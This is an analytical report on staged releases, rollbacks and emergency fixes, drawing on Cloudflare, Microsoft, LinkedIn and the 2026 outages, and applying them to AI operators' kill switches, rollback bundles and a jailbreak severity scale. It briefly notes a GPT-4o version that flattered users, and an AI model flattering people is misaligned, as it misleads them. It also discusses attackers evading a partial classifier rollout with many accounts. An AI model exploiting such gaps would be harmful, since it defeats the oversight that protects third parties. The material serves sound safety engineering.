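Their method estimates the risk of widening a release by multiplying the size of the change's effect, the share of users it affects, and the share of users in the next stage. The last two cannot fall below a set minimum, so a very harmful change counts as risky even if it reaches few people. The system then moves to the largest of five stages (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) at which the risk is tolerable. It checks the results every day with a sequential test, which accounts for the greater chance of being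 misled when results are checked repeatedly.

LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of widening a release that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. It could tolerate the higher risk because it had other systems for finding bad experiments quickly, which means a short *T* in the cost model. An operator that needs hours to recover should be much more cautious.

When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, the method would have widened 58% of them after one day at 5% of users. A full week of data would not have changed any of those decisions, but only clear signs of harm could have changed them, because the method also widens a release if the evidence is still unclear after seven days. The method roughly halved the time needed to reach 50% of users, to a median of 12 days. That is still far too slow for an emergency, but the principle of widening a test instead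 of prolonging it applies at any speed.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages at large American organisations led to claims that people were installing security fixes too quickly. AI had been finding flaws much faster than before. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

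More fixes mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each fix had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a serious fault, a batch of 170 would have a 16% chance of causing at least one fault, and a batch of 1,400 would have a 75% chance. In practice, one piece of new code often fixes several flaws, so the difference is probably smaller. A large batch still needs more testing than a small one, but administrators are also under the most pressure to install it.

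Stanciuc also describes a report in The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages. The report cited three unnamed people familiar with private talks, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the claim. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or resulted from an attack. Both accounts could be true, since rushed fixes of the same kind can cause outages at organisations whose systems are not connected.

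The table separates the causes that organisations or their contractors have stated from what others have said about security fixes.

| Organisation | Date | Cause stated by the organisation or its contractor | Evidence of a link to security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nov 12–13 | dormant defect in a July update | none published |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nov 13 | incompatible routers, according to its contractor | none published |
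| JPMorgan Chase | Nov 16 | software bug affecting internal hardware systems | unnamed sources, speaking of banks in general |
| United Airlines | Nov 16 | not stated | none published |
| Apple | Nov 17 | an internal update | none published |
| Marriott | Nov 17 | a "technical issue" | none published |
| NSA | Nov 17–20 | "scheduled routine maintenance" | a named official and several unnamed sources |

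#### The NSA

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that systems had failed to restart as expected after administrators patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that multiple sources gave the same explanation. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped find a set of PHP flaws announced in October. But it was still unknown on November 18 whether AI or people had found the flaw behind this outage, according to Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026).

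It is also unclear how hurried the work was. The patching followed an alert from the previous month, and the agency called the work scheduled maintenance.

A short test should catch a fault that stops a system from restarting. If one machine in ten had this problem, patching 30 machines first would have given about a 95% chance of seeing it. There is no public account of whether the NSA did this. The disruption lasted three days, and the agency staggered employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). With a recovery time of 72 hours and the other figures from the example, the 15-minute test would be worthwhile unless the continuing harm was more than about 2.6 times the harm from the outage itself. The network was also internal, so outsiders probably had less chance of reaching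 the flaw than on a public website.

The explanations from JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott are too brief to show whether urgent fixes were involved. Apple's internal update could have been a security patch or something unrelated. The unnamed sources did not publicly link any bank's outage to a specific patch.

#### Microsoft

The faulty update behind Microsoft's outage had been in use since the summer, so the outage did not follow a hurried release. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft has said AI did not cause the outage, but has not said what the original update was meant to fix.

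In its final report, Microsoft (2026) explains that the defect affected only a Windows configuration used by Exchange Online, not the standard version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft now attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas its preliminary report had blamed an unrelated problem from the day before. Without the defect, the servers could have handled all three conditions that triggered it: reduced capacity, extra Teams traffic and the daily peak.

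A longer staged rollout would have been a poor way to find this defect. If each of the three conditions held independently for one hour in 20, all three would coincide for one hour in 8,000, or about once in 11 months. A month-long rollout would have only about a 9% chance of including that hour. Engineers could have created the conditions in an afternoon by running a heavy load on newer machines with some of them switched off. When a fault depends on a rare combination of conditions, testing under harder conditions is more useful than testing for longer.

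#### The FAA

At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on November 13, radio and radar links became unstable at 17 of the 22 FAA centres that control aircraft between airports. The agency stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 pm (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days (The Straits Times, 2026, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*).

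L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blamed two types of router that did not work properly together. Replacing one circuit's copper cable with optical fibre made the problem worse, and the routers flooded the network with messages. The FAA counted 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. By November 30, it had not independently confirmed the contractor's explanation, according to CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026). The equipment maker HPE said its device on the network had worked exactly as configured, and that HPE did not make the router for which L3Harris had requested a software change (Burke, 2026, in *L3Harris Technologies*).

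L3Harris said the incompatibility had escaped years of testing, and it had already moved more than 70% of the network to fibre. If the company is right, the outage had nothing to do with a rushed security patch. In the cost model, a fault in the test stage affects only the share *f* of users who have received the change. L3Harris was upgrading one circuit at a time, which seems very cautious for a staged rollout. A change to one circuit still disrupted most of the country's control centres, so the small first stage did not limit the damage.

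## Which designs allow a fast response without a shared failure?

On December 19, 2025, two weeks after its second major outage in a month, Cloudflare announced a repair programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". A Code Orange takes priority over all other work at the company, which had declared only one before. Cloudflare assumed that its engineers would keep making mistakes and tried to limit the damage from each one to a small part of the network. In February 2026, one of the programme's own changes caused another outage. Cloudflare finished the work that spring.

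### The "Fail Small" reforms

The main new tool, Snapstone, releases settings the way Cloudflare already released programs. Engineers choose what to protect, which could be a data file like the one behind the November outage or a switch like the one in December. Snapstone packages each change, sends it to a small part of the network, monitors the results, and then automatically either widens the release or restores the old setting. Teams could set this up themselves before, but Cloudflare says it took each team so much work that coverage was uneven.

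Each team decides what counts as a failed release. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that fewer than 0.1% of requests over ten minutes may end in a server error. The more requests a change breaks, the sooner it exceeds the limit. With steady traffic and no other errors, a change that breaks every request in the test group exceeds it after 0.6 seconds, plus the time needed to collect the measurements. A change that breaks 1% of requests exceeds it after a minute, and one that breaks 0.05% never does. A stricter limit would catch smaller faults but also stop more good releases. Engineers test the limits by replaying measurements from past incidents to see how long the system would have taken to react.

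Cloudflare also changed how its programs handle a setting they can't read. They now try the last known good version first, which the company calls "fail stale", and fail open or closed only if that doesn't work.

Cloudflare now runs some services as separate copies for different groups of customers. One copy of Workers, which runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's network, handles only free customers. New versions go there first, so a bad one should break only a small percentage of free customers' traffic before the system reverses it. The least critical groups get updates more often and more quickly. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers, many of which overlapped.

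The company also built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on April 7, 2026. Cloudflare had needed such practice since at least July 2019, when a faulty firewall rule used up the processing power of its web servers and traffic fell by 80%. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) recounts that at 14:02 UTC engineers proposed switching off the firewall worldwide, but the outage had broken the login to their control panel. Some engineers had also lost access because they hadn't used the panel recently. They switched the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later. *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) notes the irony that a company with few severe outages gets little practice at dealing with them.

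Cloudflare wrote down its coding standards as short rules, and AI reviewers check every proposed code change against them. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that let the newer traffic-handling program crash in November.

### The November fault, replayed

If Cloudflare's database produced the same oversized bot-detection file today, Snapstone would send it to a small part of the network first. The servers there would reject the file and keep using the previous one, or let traffic through if they had no previous file. Under Cloudflare's December plan, if the bot-detection module crashed anyway, the main program would give each request a passing score instead of dropping it. Customers should then notice, at worst, slightly outdated bot detection.

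In the original incident, the database eventually produced only bad files. From then on, a network that rejected bad files would keep rejecting them, and its bot detection would become increasingly out of date with no visible failure. Engineers would therefore need an alert for a file that is too old as well as for one that a server has rejected.

A rule based on server errors would also have missed the zero bot scores that Cloudflare's older program gave in November. To catch these, the team would have to monitor the scores directly, for example by checking whether the share of visitors classified as bots had suddenly changed. The size limit would also miss some bad files. The program would accept a file with 180 rows, half of them duplicates, because it is under the limit of 200.

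Staging also leaves servers with older data. Before the reform, their data was at most about five minutes old. Suppose a staged release takes 20 minutes. If releases overlap, the last servers to receive each file will be using data 20 to 25 minutes old. If each release has to finish before the next begins, their data will be 20 to 40 minutes old. Whether this delay matters depends on how quickly bot operators change their methods.

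### The outage of February 20, 2026

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses. Cloudflare announces these blocks to other networks, which then send Cloudflare the traffic for those addresses. If Cloudflare withdraws the announcement for a block, nobody can reach the websites at its addresses.

When a customer asked Cloudflare to remove a block, staff did it by hand. The company considered this risky and, as part of Fail Small, wrote a program to do it automatically. The program was supposed to fetch a list of blocks awaiting deletion at regular intervals and delete them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, publish the faulty request, and Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, works out what the engineers probably meant to send:

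```
sent:      /v1/prefixes?pending_delete
intended:  /v1/prefixes?pending_delete=true
```

The server found no value for "pending_delete", so it ignored the condition and returned every customer's address blocks. The cleanup program then began deleting them all.

The program started at 17:56 UTC. An engineer stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or roughly 22 a minute. At that rate it would have withdrawn the rest in under two and a half hours. No automatic check stopped the program, and the outage spread gradually only because the program needed time to work through its list.

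From 19:19, many customers could restore their own service through the dashboard. About 300 blocks had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to restore those settings by sending a configuration update to every machine on the network, which took from 21:08 to 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the total duration at 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline covers an hour less.

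Several safeguards failed to catch the bug. The test environment's data wasn't realistic enough to reveal it. Engineers had tested what happens when a customer removes a block, but not when a program does so without a customer's request. Releasing the program in stages could not have helped either, because the program first ran ten minutes after the release was complete. Its deletions took effect across the network immediately, because Cloudflare was not yet releasing changes to the address database in stages.

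Hochstein observes that work intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident, and that a known risk remains until its fix is ready. Staged configuration wasn't yet in place for this database, so the outage is weak evidence against it. The outage is better evidence that automation needs its own limits, because staff working by hand would be unlikely to have deleted 1,100 blocks in 50 minutes. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker, which halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. A limit of 50 withdrawals an hour, for example, would have stopped the program in a little over two minutes.

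### When the saved copy is also bad

Staged releases and saved copies of working settings both failed to prevent a worldwide outage of Microsoft's Azure Front Door on October 29, 2025. The service carries traffic to customers' websites and to many of Microsoft's own services. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that a change passed through every stage because the servers loaded the new settings, reported success, and crashed only later, while clearing away old data in the background. By then the release system had saved the faulty settings as the new last known good.

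Recovery took about four and a half hours. Each server stored customers' settings in a form it could load quickly, but a bug in the recovery process discarded these converted copies. The servers had to convert hundreds of thousands of customers' settings again, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier post.

Three weeks earlier, the release system had blocked some faulty data, but engineers bypassed the protection while cleaning up the data by hand. The data then caused an outage, mainly in Europe and Africa.

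Microsoft now makes servers finish all their processing before they report success. It has also added a "Food Taster", a separate process on each server that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. If the Food Taster crashes, the server rejects the change. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent out a deliberately faulty setting. The Food Taster crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. This test quickly catches settings that crash a program, but it would miss one that only produces wrong answers.

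Microsoft also moved some critical services to separate servers that run on day-old settings. If a fault appears within a day, those servers won't have received the faulty settings. If one customer's stored settings are faulty, a server now discards only that customer's copy.

### Keeping the previous model ready

These designs come from network companies, so applying them to AI models takes some inference. An AI operator's last known good configuration would include the weights, system prompt and classifier settings that worked together. Restoring only some of these could produce a combination that nobody has tested, and a prompt written for one model may not suit another.

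OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. An operator could be faster if each group of servers kept the previous weights on its own disks. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and central storage can send out one terabyte per second. A thousand groups would need about 17 minutes to fetch a copy each. If each group instead read a local copy at 10 gigabytes per second, it would need 100 seconds, however many other groups were doing the same. Local copies should cost little, because disk space is cheap compared with the chips that run the model. Keeping a tenth of the servers running the old version would be much more expensive but would give some users a working model immediately.

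Keeping one old version to roll back to may not be enough, because it may have the same fault. OpenAI's previous GPT-4o also flattered users, and Anthropic took about four weeks to discover that it was sending some requests to the wrong servers. If an operator changes its prompt twice a week and takes four weeks to find a fault, the last good prompt is about eight versions back. Prompts are short, so the operator can keep them all. It should also wait after a rollout before marking the new version as good, because marking it immediately can label a faulty version as good, as happened at Microsoft.

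Rolling back to an older bundle may also remove protection against jailbreaks discovered since, a risk that doesn't arise with Cloudflare's bot file. An operator should therefore be able to restore an old model while keeping the newest classifier, and should test that combination in advance.

Separate copies for different customers would probably help too. An AI company could give hospitals and utilities a version that other customers had already used for a week. But those customers would be the last to get improvements, and an urgent safety fix might need to reach them by a different route.

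### Designing a kill switch for a model

During an outage in 2019, Cloudflare's engineers switched off only the firewall, which brought websites back while the company's other protections kept working. An AI operator could likewise prepare switches for single capabilities instead of having to withdraw a whole model. Tools, such as code execution and web browsing, are the simplest cases, because no prompt can make the model use a tool that the operator has disconnected.

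A model's knowledge is harder to switch off. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, ranging from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. In principle, an operator with such categories could block one more in an emergency and leave the rest alone. But jailbreaks often work by getting requests past the classifier, so blocking a category may not stop the requests that caused the emergency. An operator that can't tell which capability is dangerous, or can't block it reliably, still needs a switch for the whole model.

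Operators need to rehearse using their switches on live traffic because test systems rarely receive every kind of request. They could regularly switch off a capability or model for 0.1% of conversations and check that users get a sensible refusal or a working substitute. They should rehearse with each type of rule and route, since Cloudflare's firewall switch failed in December 2025 on a type of rule it had never been tried on. After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised a related exercise, releasing bad changes on purpose to see whether its systems detected and reversed them.

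A small rehearsal can't show whether the backup has enough capacity for everyone. Microsoft tested this in February 2026 by simulating the complete loss of Azure Front Door, and its critical services moved to their backup without disruption. An AI operator could run a similar test in one region when traffic is low.

The switch must also work when the rest of the service doesn't. In 2019 Cloudflare's engineers could not log in through their own failed network, and in 2024 OpenAI's engineers could not send commands through an overloaded control plane. A switch for a model should therefore have its own login, network route and spare capacity. The people allowed to use the switch should not need the model to operate it, for example to look up the instructions.

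An operator can stop servers it cannot reach by giving them permissions that expire. Each server would run the model only while it held a valid permission, which the operator would renew regularly. With one-hour permissions, a server that lost all contact would stop within an hour. But if the renewal system failed for longer than that, every server would stop, and the safety control would itself cause a shared failure. Longer permissions would make such an outage less likely but leave a dangerous model running for longer. An operator might choose an hour for a model that could help attack a power grid, and a week for one that could not.

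### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A fast switch is of limited use without a rule for when to use it. After the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that scores each cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools or weaker models can do the same | the jailbreak speeds up even experts |
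| Breadth | it works on a single vulnerability | it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes skilled prompting and many attempts | it works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | finding it takes months of specialist work | it is already public |

Anthropic adds the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational, however easy or famous it is. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they can't lower it.

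Anthropic has promised to act on the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. An example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic has also set up a team to monitor incoming reports at all hours, because it can't start confirming severity until someone reads the report.

The scale rates a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have given attackers a new capability. Every security scanner can find it today, so a jailbreak that let a model find it now would rate zero. By the same reasoning, an operator could relax an emergency restriction once other tools can do what it blocks.

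The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably have scored at or near zero on this scale, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same work. That score would not have justified an emergency response, let alone a withdrawal. Measuring what attackers gain is reasonable, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that supports its side of the dispute. Discoverability is a weaker basis for a decision. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on this criterion, even though an attacker may already have found it independently, and publication could raise its score to the maximum overnight.

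In the break-even formula, the scale helps estimate the harm that continues while engineers test a fix, but not the chance that the fix is faulty or the damage a faulty fix would do. Two jailbreaks with the same rating may therefore need different responses. The operator should use a well-rehearsed switch at once if it can stop the jailbreak, but a brief test on a small group may be worth the delay if the only remedy is a classifier that engineers finished training an hour ago.

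Governments also need to decide when to act. On June 26, 2026, while Fable 5 was still suspended, the Washington research group CNAS recommended that the US government set up a standing process to collect reports of jailbreaks, assess how severe each jailbreak is and choose a proportionate response (CNAS, 2026). It also proposed monthly meetings between model providers and two government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

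### Slower releases for ordinary prompt changes

Most prompt changes are not emergencies, so they can wait through a soak period. Anthropic promised such periods for changes that might make its models less intelligent. They give slow problems time to appear, but the right length depends on the fault. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning began only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. Half an hour of testing on new sessions could never have triggered it, but a longer soak would have helped. Although the length limit in the prompt reduced quality from the first request, the effect was so small that engineers needed a wide range of tests to see it.

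Anthropic also promised to apply each model-specific change only to the intended model. It had written the length limit for Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, but the limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Restricting it to Opus 4.7 would have spared users of the older models. More of the company's staff now have to use the public version of Claude Code, because many had been using a test version that could behave differently.

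The promise has no explicit exception for emergencies. A new instruction that stops a model from encouraging self-harm might also make it slightly worse at programming, so it would seem to require a soak period. An operator should decide in advance which changes can skip this period, so that staff don't have to argue about it while the harm continues.

### Does the emergency lane become the usual one?

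Cloudflare's view of how quickly to roll out changes shifted within about a month. On the day of the November outage, it defended sending out its bot file "frequently and rapidly as bad actors change their tactics quickly". By December 19 it had concluded that near-instant changes were useful but "rarely necessary". Both positions can be right if attackers take hours to adapt, because a 20-minute delay would then do little harm. Cloudflare hasn't published the figures needed to check this, such as how many more bots get through when the file is 20 minutes older.

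Microsoft's practice supports the later view. Azure Front Door also uses regularly updated data to recognise attacks, and Tiwari and colleagues report that each daily update spends over 12 hours in staged testing. Customers' own changes used to reach all of Front Door's servers in 5 to 10 minutes, but after the October outages Microsoft slowed them to about 45 minutes. By March 2026 it had cut this to about 20 minutes and was aiming for 15. A customer who adds a rule to block an attack has to wait that long for full protection, so Microsoft was keen to regain speed.

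An operator could release most changes in stages and reserve a faster route for emergencies, but staff may come to use that route for everything. The firewall rule that caused Cloudflare's 2019 outage was a minor change, meant only to record what it would have blocked. The written procedure still allowed engineers to send it to the whole network at once, because firewall rules sometimes have to stop new attacks. Engineers had handled 476 such changes in 60 days, about one every three hours, and most were probably not emergencies.

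After that outage, Cloudflare promised to release ordinary firewall rules in stages and keep instant release for active attacks. It evidently didn't extend this to other settings, because both outages in late 2025 began with routine changes that went out instantly. Skipping the staged release is tempting because it saves time on every change and rarely causes harm. If an engineer makes one change a day and one in 1,000 is faulty, skipping it will cause harm, on average, once in almost three years.

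Microsoft has responded by removing the bypass. Even maintenance work must now go through the same stages and checks. This prevents misuse, but urgent changes can't go faster than the checks allow. This works only because the checks are quick. Tiwari and colleagues say each stage can detect incompatible settings within ten seconds. AI operators can't measure a slight loss of quality in that time, so a strict ban on bypasses would suit them less well.

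As a compromise, the operator could reserve the fast lane for actions that staff have already rehearsed, such as switching off a tool or returning to a saved bundle. New text and new classifiers would still go through at least a short test. Each fast-lane change could require a second person's approval and expire after a few hours unless someone renewed it through the normal process. The operator could also publish, at least internally, how often staff used the fast lane and how many of those uses were real emergencies, which would reveal whether it had become a route for routine changes, as a rate of one use every three hours would indicate.

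### Who waits for protection?

The order of rollout stages determines who bears which risk. Cloudflare starts with free customers, so they are the first to be harmed by a faulty fix but also the first to be protected by one that works. The customers who pay most may have to wait longest for that protection.

For AI models the people at risk are often not users at all. A jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital harms its patients, who have no say in which accounts get the new classifier first. Attackers can also look for an account that doesn't have it yet. If the classifier covers a share *c* of accounts, chosen at random, and an attacker opens *k* accounts, the chance that at least one is unprotected is

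1 − *cᵏ*.

When the rollout has reached 90% of accounts, an attacker with ten accounts has about a 65% chance of having at least one that it hasn't reached. The rollout at that stage therefore prevents much less than 90% of the harm from determined attackers, although it may prevent about 90% of the harm from casual misuse.

The early stages of a gradual safety fix rollout do little to stop determined attackers, so they are mainly useful for showing whether the fix works. Once the operator trusts the fix, moving slowly from 10% to 50% to 90% mostly gives attackers more time. A short test followed by a quick release to everyone would be better, provided engineers can still reverse the change if they find a fault later.
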